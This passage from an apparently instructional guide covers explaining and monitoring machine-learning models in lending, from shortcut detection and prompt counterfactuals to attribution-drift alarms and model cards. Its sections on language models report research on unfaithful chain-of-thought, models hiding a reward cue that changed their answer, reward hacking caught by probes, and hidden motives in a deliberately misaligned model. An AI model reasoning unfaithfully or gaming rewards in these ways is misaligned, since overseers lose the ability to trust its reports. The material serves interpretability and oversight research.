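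A lender can search for shortcuts more directly by comparing default rates by branch, form version and date, then checking whether a model can work out the branch from the other features. It can also train a model on the suspected shortcut alone. Larson and Leach did this with the identification codes that lawyers had stamped on 92% of the pages. A classifier given only features of the codes was right 69% of the time, whereas guessing among 16 equally common categories would be right about 6% of the time. A leading model's score fell by 11 percentage points when the codes were removed. Finally, the lender should test on data from somewhere else. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* describes COVID-19 models that were trained on X-rays of children and, when used on adults, predicted whether the patient was a child.

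### Describing differences in words

Text, such as loan officers' notes or customer complaints, may have no obvious features to count. A language model can compare two datasets by reading pairs of documents from them, proposing differences and summarising those differences, but this is expensive for large datasets. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a language model's internal numbers into a long list in which only a few entries are nonzero at once. Each entry tends to match a concept that people can name, and the paper's autoencoder had about 61,500 entries with descriptions.

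The method runs every document through the language model and records which features become active. For each feature, it compares the share of documents that activate it in the two datasets. Language models then turn the largest differences into at most ten statements and check how often each statement is true of the documents in each dataset. In a comparison with nine other models, for example, Grok-4's answers clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. Methods that relied on language models alone used two to eight times as many tokens and generally found smaller differences.

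The researchers also tested the method on datasets whose differences they already knew. They scored a feature 1 if it matched the true difference and 0.5 if it was related, and the top features averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. In another test, they hid ten documents with odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They found the combinations by searching for features that occurred together unusually often, while a language model that read the documents directly found them only when the documents were in certain orders.

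The final check matters because there are so many comparisons. With 61,500 features, testing each at the 5% significance level could produce about 3,000 differences between two random halves of the same dataset. The check is safer when run on documents that weren't used to propose the statements. Since a language model does the checking and can make mistakes, people should also read a sample of the documents.

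### Comparing training data with live data

These comparisons work equally well between a lender's training data and recent loan applications. The lender can compare counts and missing values, or train a model to tell old records from new ones, as the X-ray network told hospitals apart. A model that does no better than chance on held-out records has found no difference. If it does better, its attributions suggest which features to examine.

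ProtoDash can choose training records that best represent the live applicants. Suppose applicants with high income and high debt make up 10% of the training data but 50% of live applicants. The weight on that group's prototype would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the lender would know that it now depends heavily on what used to be a small group. If 20% of live applicants had low income and low debt, a group missing from the training data in this example, no choice of weights could get MMD² below 0.2², or 0.04. The criticisms would then be live applicants unlike any past borrower.

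Checks that need labels have to wait for loan outcomes. Some differences between the training data and live applications will exist from the first day, because the training data leave out rejected applicants. To see what has changed since launch, the lender should also keep the applications from the model's first weeks and compare later ones with them.

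## Explaining language models in use

A lender might also use a language model, for example to summarise loan officers' notes about applicants. The loan model always gives the same application the same score, but a language model returns paragraphs that can differ each time it is given the same prompt. They differ because the model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed.

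The input is different too. Instead of a fixed set of features, the model receives a prompt that may contain instructions, notes and passages that a search system has retrieved from the lender's documents. The lender may also rent the model from a vendor and see only what the vendor's interface returns, which limits the explanations it can produce:

| What the operator can see | What the operator can do |
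|---|---|
| Outputs only | Change the prompt and run it again, or ask the model for its reasons |
| Token probabilities | Measure how a change in the prompt affects the probability of one particular answer |
| Weights and internal activity | Compute gradients, train probes, or translate the activity into words |

### Prompt counterfactuals

A counterfactual for the loan model is a change that reverses a decision. A summary is not a decision, and rerunning the same prompt may change it anyway. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, solve both problems by choosing a property that a separate classifier can detect in the output, such as toxicity, and explaining how often it occurs. Their method works as follows:

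1. Choose the property, a way to combine the classifier's results over many runs (such as the share of toxic outputs), and a threshold.
2. Run the original prompt many times. If the combined score is not above the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
3. Divide the prompt into pieces, such as words or sentences. Replace one piece at a time with underscores and run each altered prompt the same number of times.
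4. Report each piece whose removal brings the score below the threshold.
5. Try combinations of the remaining pieces, smallest first, until there are enough explanations or time runs out.

Suppose 14 out of 20 summaries of one applicant's notes call her a risky borrower. Masking the sentence about her maternity leave reduces this to 4, while masking any other sentence makes little difference. The lender now knows it has a problem that it might not have noticed from a single summary.

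The explanation depends on how the user scores the outputs. Goethals and colleagues asked GPT-2 for "a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, so that word explained why the stories were negative on average. But many of the stories were still negative without it, so a user who wanted almost no negative stories would have got a different explanation or none.

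The main tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and OLMo 2 with one billion. In the first test, the models wrote news stories from headlines and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. For a headline about RFK Jr. challenging Trump to a debate, eight out of ten stories from each model were right-leaning. Replacing "RFK" with underscores reduced this to three for Llama. For OLMo, replacing any one of five words, including "to", reduced it to one or zero. Since "to" has no political content, the underscores may have caused part of the drop by making the text look less like a headline. Adding underscores without removing a word would test this.

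The researchers then took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to how often they appeared in headlines, and found 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's stories for these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", reduced the figure to 31.4%. The synonym test is the better evidence that wording matters, because it kept the topics the same.

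The other two tasks gave weaker results. Only 0.6% of OLMo's outputs were toxic on a standard set of prompts, so the researchers ran each prompt 100 times. New prompts built from words in the explanations produced toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from words in the most toxic prompts. With 100 trials of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

For story prompts, the average negative-sentiment score was 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences that the method identified reduced it to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so most of the improvement did not depend on which sentences were paraphrased. The gap might be larger for longer prompts, because the random sentence was also part of an explanation in 31.6% of cases.

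Ten runs per prompt, the number used for headlines and stories, is a small sample. Suppose 60% of a prompt's outputs have some property and masking a certain word has no effect. Fewer than five of the ten outputs would still have the property about 17% of the time, which would make the word look like an explanation. In a 12-word headline where no word matters, the chance of at least one such false explanation is 89%. An operator should therefore rerun each explanation with a fresh, larger sample before acting on it.

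Larger samples increase the number of outputs the search needs. With ten runs per test, a 12-word prompt needs 130 outputs to test the original and each word individually, and another 660 to test every pair of words. With 100 runs per test, a 200-sentence document needs about 20,000 outputs to test the original and each sentence individually, before testing any pairs.

If a model leans the same way whatever the prompt contains, the search will find no edit that changes the result. Goethals and colleagues point out that this is still informative, because it suggests that the cause lies in the model and not in the wording of the prompt.

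### Testing whether the model used a cited passage

Many systems retrieve passages and instruct the model to cite them. Suppose an employee asks the lender's assistant for the highest debt-to-income ratio the lender accepts. The assistant answers 40% and cites a page of the lending policy. The employee can check whether the page supports the answer, but even if it does, the model may not have used it. Because 40% is a common limit, the model could have learned it in training and then cited a page that supports it.

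When the policy changes, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old limit while citing the new document.

The simplest test is to remove the passage and run the prompt again several times. If the answer is still 40%, it did not depend on that passage alone. Another retrieved passage may contain the same limit, in which case removing only one of them would not change the answer.

A better test is for the lender to change 40% to 37% everywhere in the retrieved text. If the answers change to 37%, the model was almost certainly using the text, because it is unlikely to produce 37% from memory. If the answers stay at 40%, the citation is misleading even though the original page supported the answer.

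With access to token probabilities, the operator can measure the effect of a passage without generating new answers. It takes the original answer and computes

log P(answer | prompt with the passage) − log P(answer | prompt without it)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 when the passage is in the prompt and 0.3 and 0.6 when it is not. The products are 0.72 and 0.18, so the passage makes this answer four times as likely. This calculation has no sampling error, but it covers only one exact wording, and the model might express the same fact in other words.

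The operator can also treat passages as features and compute their Shapley values, which requires evaluating only eight coalitions for three passages. If two of the passages contain the limit and either is enough to produce the answer, each gets half the credit and the third gets none. This solves the problem of duplicate passages.

Attribution methods can also score individual words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes how researchers have recently adapted these methods to models that generate text. When a model checks a claim against evidence, for example, the highest-scoring words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". But separate scores can't show whether the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, so some methods score pairs of words instead.

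### Reasons the model gives for itself

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Reasoning models also write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Sun distinguishes the faithfulness of such text from its plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable people find it. Language models are very good at writing plausible text, so its plausibility is little evidence that it is faithful.

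Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's reasoning by asking the model a question with and without a misleading hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. They then count how often the reasoning mentions the hint in cases where the hint changed the answer.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did. But it also matters where the model mentions them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for keywords from the hint:

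| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning omits the hint** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only about 33%. An operator whose vendor returns only the answer would therefore miss most of these mentions. The 88% may also overstate how often the reasoning discloses the hint's influence, because reasoning can repeat a hint without indicating that it affected the answer.

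Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured an overall faithfulness of 69.7% when a language model judged the outputs and 82.6% when a procedure that relied partly on keywords scored the same outputs. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two figures differed by 43 percentage points. The study found DeepSeek-R1 faithful in 74.8% of cases, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for the same model in 2025. A single percentage for a model therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and scoring method produced it.

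A more recent model clearly responded to a cue it didn't mention. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions indicating that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

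A model's stated reasons can be unfaithful because ordinary training doesn't force them to match the computation that produced the answer. The model learns to write explanations from text in which people justify their conclusions, and later training often rewards explanations that look good to a reader. If the lender's model rates an applicant as risky because of her maternity leave, it can still write a sensible explanation about her debt, which may even be correct about lending in general.

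A model may also do part of its reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Results from 2025 may therefore be too optimistic about current models.

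These reasons are still useful. A lender can check written arithmetic or a quoted policy without knowing whether the model relied on it. The lender can also test a stated reason. If the reason given for a poor assessment is unstable employment, the lender can remove the employment history from the prompt and see whether the assessment changes.

Reasoning that openly describes cheating or an improper motive deserves investigation, but the absence of such statements is only weak evidence that the model is behaving properly. Fluent reasoning may also persuade readers more than it should, which is another reason to test it.

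### Explanations from internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An operator with access to the activations can look for signs of things that do not appear in the model's output.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations from labelled examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and reports a detection if the sum is high. This takes very little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

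A probe can detect only what its developers trained it to detect. As with the X-ray network that could identify hospitals, a successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. One way to test whether the model uses it is to alter the activations and see if the output changes.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use to compare datasets, find features without anyone choosing them in advance. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that there can be millions of features, too many for people to interpret one by one, and uses language models to describe them. An operator who reads "this feature represents debt" is therefore relying on a second explanation, the language model's description, which may also be wrong.

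Other tools turn activations into words. The Jacobian lens uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) extend this method in *Circuits Updates*. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations.

Natural language autoencoders, studied by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, use two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

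This training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, and many descriptions contain false details. One quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket, though the prompt contained no such phrase. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across several tokens.

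The descriptions have still helped researchers find faults that they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before it began, often before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

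In another case, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. A separate method that traces the effect of sparse autoencoder features also indicated this. The descriptions mentioned deception too, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

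Editing the descriptions is a more direct test. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made related edits. They then converted the old and new descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the description had captured something that affected the output, though not completely.

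Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed most of the time.

Anthropic also found that the descriptions showed signs of Opus 4.6 recognising a test in 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. This difference suggests that the descriptions measure something real, though the evidence is indirect because nobody can directly observe what the model recognised.

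In May 2026, the computation needed to produce these descriptions limited their use. The system writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so Anthropic considered it impractical to run on every token of a long conversation. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic's production monitors were using output from tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team did not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

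A lender that rents a model through an ordinary interface cannot use any of these tools itself. A lender that runs an open-weight model can train its own probes, and can use the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic has released for several such models. It should treat a worrying description from an autoencoder as a reason to edit the prompt and rerun the model, not as proof of what the model was doing.

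## Producing and monitoring explanations on live traffic

A live service has to explain predictions as new ones arrive, and its operator needs to notice when the explanations change. The fraud model described earlier scores about 4.2 million transactions a day, or 49 a second on average. Explaining all of them with Kernel SHAP, at 200,000 scores per explanation, would take 840 billion extra scores a day. Tree SHAP with training counts is far more practical, since it needs about 576,000 steps per explanation, or 28 million steps a second for all the traffic.

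### Which requests to explain, and when

Few explanations have to be ready at the same moment as the score:

| Purpose | Requests to explain | When to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Helping an analyst review a blocked payment | Blocked payments | With the score |
| Writing refusal letters | All refusals | In an overnight batch |
| Answering a complaint | One | On request, from the log |
| Monitoring the model | A random sample | In an hourly or daily batch |

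A service can also show a quick approximation first and compute a more exact explanation later. The two may differ on which feature mattered most, so the operator should decide in advance which one is the official explanation.

A sample of predictions is enough for monitoring because it can estimate average attributions accurately. In the loan model with equally common applicant types, the absolute value of income's attribution is either 0.175 or 0.225, with a mean of 0.20. With 1,000 sampled applications, the standard error of that mean is only about 0.0008. Monitoring small groups requires a larger sample, since a group that makes up 1% of applicants would supply only about ten of the 1,000.

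The monitoring software can compute these averages without storing every attribution. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that uses small running summaries called sketches. To track a mean, each server keeps a count and a sum for every hour, and the software adds these up across servers and hours. A lender could do the same with the attributions and their absolute values.

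### Faster approximations

Using fewer samples or a smaller baseline set makes an explanation faster to compute but adds random error. This error matters most in a letter explaining a decision to one person. It partly cancels out when many attributions are averaged, but not when their absolute values are averaged. In that case, even a feature with no effect gets a positive average. A lender that changes the number of samples may therefore see attributions appear to drift when nothing else has changed.

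Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid extra queries to the model altogether. Their method takes logged inputs and predictions and fits a single additive model to them:

prediction ≈ G + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

G is the best guess when no features are known, and each f is a learned function of one feature. During fitting, the software hides random subsets of features, so each function has to be useful whichever other features are known. To explain another prediction, the software then only has to evaluate these functions.

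A test of this approach used a language model that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts, running without a graphics processor. The first explanation took 1,160 seconds, and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds. SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per explanation.

Rule of Thumb is fast because it measures how much a feature's value helps someone predict the output, whereas SHAP in its usual form measures how the output responds when software changes the feature. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, age lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb and raised it according to SHAP.

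Rule of Thumb's attributions can differ widely from interventional Shapley values. In the earlier case where every applicant has both advantages or neither and the formula is 0.2 + 0.6I, interventional Shapley values gave an applicant with both advantages 0.30 for income and 0 for debt. If Rule of Thumb hides each feature half the time and minimises squared error, it gives 0.20 to each. These add up to 0.40, more than the 0.30 difference between her score and the average, because each feature has to stand in for the other when that one is hidden.

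An engineer who wants to know whether the model uses debt therefore shouldn't rely on Rule of Thumb. It is more useful to an auditor who has only logs. It is also harder to deceive with models that behave differently on altered inputs, because it uses only real inputs. Rawal and colleagues ran ten tests with models built to hide their use of race or gender. Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every test, while the rate for LIME and SHAP exceeded 5% only once.

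### What to log

A lender that receives a complaint months after a decision has to reproduce the explanation from its records. Each entry in the log prevents a particular problem:

| Record | Problem without it |
|---|---|
| Request identifier and time | Staff can't match the score to a complaint or a later outcome |
| Model version | A rerun may explain a newer model |
| Input exactly as the model received it | Staff may have corrected the application or changed the code that prepares features |
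| Score, cut-off and decision | Nobody can check that the rerun gives the original result |
| Baseline, method, software version, settings and random seed | A rerun may give different attributions, for example because a new release has changed the defaults |
| Explanation as delivered | The lender can't show what it told the applicant |

The log should point to a saved copy of the baseline data. A description such as "last month's applicants" is not enough if late applications or corrections can change the set. The lender can test its logs by regularly trying to reproduce a few old explanations from the records alone.

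Logs are also more useful if monitoring software can connect them to alarms. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks and companies in financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. One participant's team recorded every configuration version but had no automatic check for whether a sudden shift in the data coincided with a new version.

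### An alarm at Google

Attribution drift is a change over time in how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an example from October 2019. Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of people a day, received an alert that one feature had become less important. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Gruia quickly retrained the model, after which two other features became more important and accuracy recovered.

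The feature came from another team. An investigation found that an infrastructure migration had greatly reduced the share of cases for which the feature had a value.

This is good evidence that attribution monitoring can catch a serious fault. But the account comes from a post promoting Google's monitoring product, and it doesn't compare the alert with simpler checks, such as a count of missing values, which would probably have caught the same fault.

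Retraining worked because other features could replace the lost one. Retraining on the affected loans would be harder for a lender, which would have to wait years for their outcomes. The lender could instead retrain on its old records without the feature, or go back to the old data source.

Taly and Sato give several reasons to monitor attributions as well as inputs. A large change in an input may barely affect the score, whereas attributions are in the same units as the score. This also makes them comparable across numeric, categorical and image inputs. Because attributions can be added together, an operator can track their total for a group of related features, such as all those about a loan's type.

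### Two ways to measure attribution drift

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains Model Monitor's approach with an invented example about college admissions:

| Source of the attributions | SAT score | GPA | Class rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Live data | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The tool compares the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It lists the features in their live order, takes each feature's training attribution, and divides it by log₂(i + 1), where i is the feature's place in the list. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

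DCG = 0.05/log₂2 + 0.50/log₂3 + 0.70/log₂4 = 0.050 + 0.315 + 0.350 = 0.715

The same calculation with the features in their training order gives the highest possible value:

ideal DCG = 0.70/log₂2 + 0.50/log₂3 + 0.05/log₂4 = 0.700 + 0.315 + 0.025 = 1.040

NDCG is the ratio of the two, 0.715/1.040, or about 0.69. The tool raises an alarm because this is below 0.90.

The live attributions affect NDCG only through their order. If all three fell to a tenth of their training values, NDCG would still be a perfect 1. If only SAT score and GPA swapped places, it would be 0.93, so the most important feature could lose the top rank without triggering an alarm. When an alarm goes off, the record described in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* contains one NDCG score per model output and doesn't name the features whose rank changed.

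Google's tool compares each feature's mean absolute attribution, so an engineer can see which attributions changed and by how much. In the admissions example, if the table shows these means, the mean falls by 0.60 for SAT score and by 0.30 for GPA, and rises by 0.65 for class rank.

However, taking absolute values can hide a serious fault. Suppose an error in the loan system makes every applicant's income arrive as 0, while half of applicants still have low debt. If the baseline remains the four equally common kinds of applicant, income's attribution is −0.175 or −0.225 for everyone. Its mean absolute value is still 0.20. But the mean of the signed attributions falls from 0 to −0.20, which matches the drop in the average score from 0.45 to 0.25.

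A lender should therefore track the signed mean as well. If the baseline stays fixed, the signed means of all the features add up to the average live score minus the average baseline score.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Taly and Sato show two other ways in which monitoring can fail. In their example, the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, a rule known as XOR. The model simply outputs x₁. The inputs in each row of this table are equally common:

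| Data | Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Correct answers | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Live, first case | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Live, second case | (1, 0) only | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the model goes from always right to always wrong, but the attributions stay the same. The model doesn't use x₂, so x₂'s attribution is always zero, and half the inputs still have x₁ = 1. The average prediction stays the same too. Monitoring the inputs would catch the problem, because x₂ has changed from always 0 to always 1.

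The second case can cause a false alarm. The mean absolute attribution of x₁, measured against a baseline of x₁ = 0, doubles from 0.5 to 1, but the model's predictions are all still correct.

Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both inputs and attributions. An operator then has to decide whether a change in one signal is enough to trigger an alert. One team in the focus groups had too many false alarms, so it acted only when several signals changed together, such as a feature's missing values and the model's predictions. This rule makes alarms more reliable, but it would have missed the first XOR case, where only one input changed. A sensible compromise is to send urgent alerts for combined changes and put single changes in a daily report.

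### Explaining why predictions moved

A lender can see from an alarm or a falling approval rate that something changed, but not which applicants were responsible. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in the average prediction among changes in the population. It uses a decision tree's splits to define groups, then computes Shapley values for the changes in the groups' proportions.

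The loan model can be written as a tree that splits on income and then on debt. Suppose the share of applicants with high incomes falls from 50% to 30%, and the share of high-income applicants who have low debt also falls from 50% to 30%. Half of low-income applicants still have low debt. The average score then falls from 0.45 to 0.352.

| Order of changes | Effect of fewer high incomes | Effect of more debt among high earners |
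|---|---|---|
| Income first | −0.080 | −0.018 |
| Debt first | −0.068 | −0.030 |
| **Average** | **−0.074** | **−0.024** |

About three-quarters of the fall therefore comes from having fewer applicants with high incomes. These values describe changes in a population, rather than one person's features as SHAP values usually do. They also depend on the tree. If the tree split on debt first, the same shift would appear as a fall in the share of applicants with low debt, from 50% to 44%, and fewer high incomes in both debt groups.

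For a model with many trees, the method tries each tree and picks the one that leaves the least of the shift unexplained. Bewley and colleagues tested this on a 100-tree model that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant. Its average prediction was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The best tree left 0.4% of this shift unexplained, compared with 31.2% for the worst, and the analysis took 1.13 seconds. For a neural network, which has no trees, the method trains one separately. The method works without outcomes, so it can't show whether the new predictions are less accurate.

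### What to check after an alarm

The first step is to confirm that the explanation settings and baseline have not changed. After that, it makes sense to start with common causes that are cheap to check:

1. Look for a pipeline fault. Compare missing values, ranges, units and update times with those from before the alarm, and check for recent changes to code or data sources. Problems with data integrity were the most common kind of failure in the focus groups, coming up in six of the seven sessions. One team discovered after several months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data.
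2. Look for a change in the population. Compare results by region, customer type and date, and ask the people who know the business about events such as a marketing campaign. A change in one country may be due to a public holiday there. In one incident from the focus groups, every group of customers was affected, which was an early sign of an internal fault.
3. Check whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, which researchers call concept drift. Suppose borrowers with high income and low debt start repaying 60% of the time instead of 80%. The model still gives them 0.8, with the same attributions, so only outcomes can reveal the problem. Concept drift alone therefore can't set off an attribution alarm, but an event such as a recession may change both who applies and who repays. Missed early payments can give a warning before the final outcomes are known.
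4. Test the effect of retraining. Run the old and new models on the same saved applications with the same baseline. Any difference beyond sampling error comes from the models, though it may be harmless if the features involved are collinear.

If the alarm started right after a model update, the fourth check should come first, because it takes little time.

Retraining is not always the right response. A participant in the study by Leest and colleagues described a model that was retrained on data affected by a temporary event. The model adapted to the event, then performed worse once it was over. A lender should also avoid retraining on faulty data, which could teach the model to expect the fault.

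### What teams monitor in practice

Most teams seem to rely on simpler signals than feature attributions. Participants in six of the seven focus groups tracked statistics about the model's predictions, and those in five tracked statistics about its inputs. Feature attributions are not in the researchers' list of what the teams recorded. Only two groups had diagrams showing how data flowed through their systems. One participant, who had no such diagram, spent about two weeks tracing a fault to a configuration change.

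Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) and found that 77% monitored their live systems. Automated monitoring was the most common approach, used by 47% of all respondents, while 19% monitored manually and 9% relied on user feedback. Finding and fixing a problem took 44% of respondents one or two days and 39% three days or more. Respondents complained about false alarms and said thresholds were hard to set.

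Explainability was a low priority for the survey's respondents. When they chose which aspects of a system to monitor, it received 4% of the selections, compared with 12% for model performance. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, and more than a third of respondents lived in Pakistan, so the exact percentages may not apply to the whole industry.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, found that attribution drift received much less attention than changes in inputs or predictions. The most common challenge, reported in 31 sources, was working out which part of a system had caused a problem. Attributions could help with this, but few sources used them for it.

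The review also found little evidence that monitoring tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated it in production. Many of the sources were product websites, and vendors have little reason to publish unfavourable tests. Buyers should therefore test a monitoring tool themselves, for example by breaking a feature in a copy of their live data and checking whether the tool detects the change.

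### Commercial tools

On 30 July 2026, Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon does not plan to add features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends combining open-source monitoring templates with Amazon QuickSight for dashboards and Amazon CloudWatch for system performance. The templates use Evidently AI to measure drift and MLflow to record the results.

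The recommended replacement is supposed to cover attribution drift, but the migration guide has no separate instructions for it. Amazon closed Clarify, its explanation service, to new customers on the same day. AWS's *Clarify availability change* tells users to run the SHAP library directly, which Clarify used internally, and to add attribution drift to their scheduled monitoring. New customers therefore have more control, but they have to choose their own baseline, comparison and alarm threshold.

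Google still offers attribution monitoring for models that use tabular data. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*, the newer version of its tool is a preview, and customers who need production-level support should use the older one. Customers can choose what fraction of requests to log and how often to analyse them (once a day by default), as Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* explains.

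A default alarm threshold can be too high for monitoring attributions. Google's default is 0.3, which its documentation describes as a distance between distributions of input values. If a lender used the same number for changes in mean absolute attribution, the income feature's attribution in the loan model could fall from 0.20 to zero without triggering an alarm.

One of Amazon's new templates sends an alert only when more than 30% of features have drifted. For the fraud model, that means at least 27 of its 87 features, so a fault in a single feature, like the one at Google, would not trigger it. Another template sets the limit at 5% and also lets users name critical features, any one of which can trigger an alert.

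## Documenting data, models and explanations

The people who investigate an alarm or a complaint are often not the people who built the model. Some of what they need is not in any log, such as why "high income" begins at one figure rather than another, or which kinds of applicant nobody tested the model on. Structured documents record these facts:

| Document | What it records | Decision it supports |
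|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | Where the data came from, how people labelled them, who is missing | Whether to buy the data or train on them |
| Model card | Intended use, test conditions, results, known limits | Whether to use the model for a particular purpose |
| System card | The whole product, including cut-offs, safeguards and human review | Whether to put the product into service |
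| Explanation card | What one explanation does and doesn't support | What its reader should do next |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, published in a journal in 2021. Data cards, a later variant, focus on provenance, collection, representativeness and ethical considerations, according to *MetaGAI* (2026). Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. Under their definition, quoted in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, a model card should include test results under different conditions, such as for people of different ages, sexes and races, and for combinations of these.

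A system card is necessary because the same model can be part of very different products. The loan model approves one of the four kinds of applicant with a cut-off of 0.6 and two with a cut-off of 0.45, but its model card could be identical in both cases. Products built on generative models need further entries. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes a card for fairness tests that records which prompts the testers used, how much results varied between random seeds, and how often the model refused to answer.

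### A datasheet and a model card for the loan model

Suppose the lender fitted its formula to the 40 past borrowers described earlier. A short datasheet could look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To fit a repayment model for personal loans |
| Contents | 40 loans from 2021, ten for each combination of income and debt |
| Sources | Application forms for income, a credit bureau for debt |
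| Definition of high income | At least $40,000 a year, the median among applicants in 2021 |
| Definition of repaid | No payment more than 90 days late in the first two years |
| Who is missing | Everyone the loan officers refused, and all self-employed people |
| Unsuitable use | Estimating how common each kind of applicant is, because staff picked ten of each |

The lender then tests the model on 40 newer loans, again ten of each kind. This time 2, 4, 5 and 7 borrowers repay, instead of 2, 3, 5 and 8. The model card could read:

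| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, released June 2026 |
| Output | Estimated probability of repayment |
| Intended use | Personal loans to employees |
| Excluded uses | Self-employed applicants, mortgages, setting interest rates |
| Test data | Loans from early 2024, none to self-employed people |
| Results | AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.75 on the training loans. Of ten borrowers who scored 0.8, seven repaid (95% confidence interval 35% to 93%) |
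| Gaps | No results by age or sex, because the test records contain neither |
| Owner | Credit risk team |

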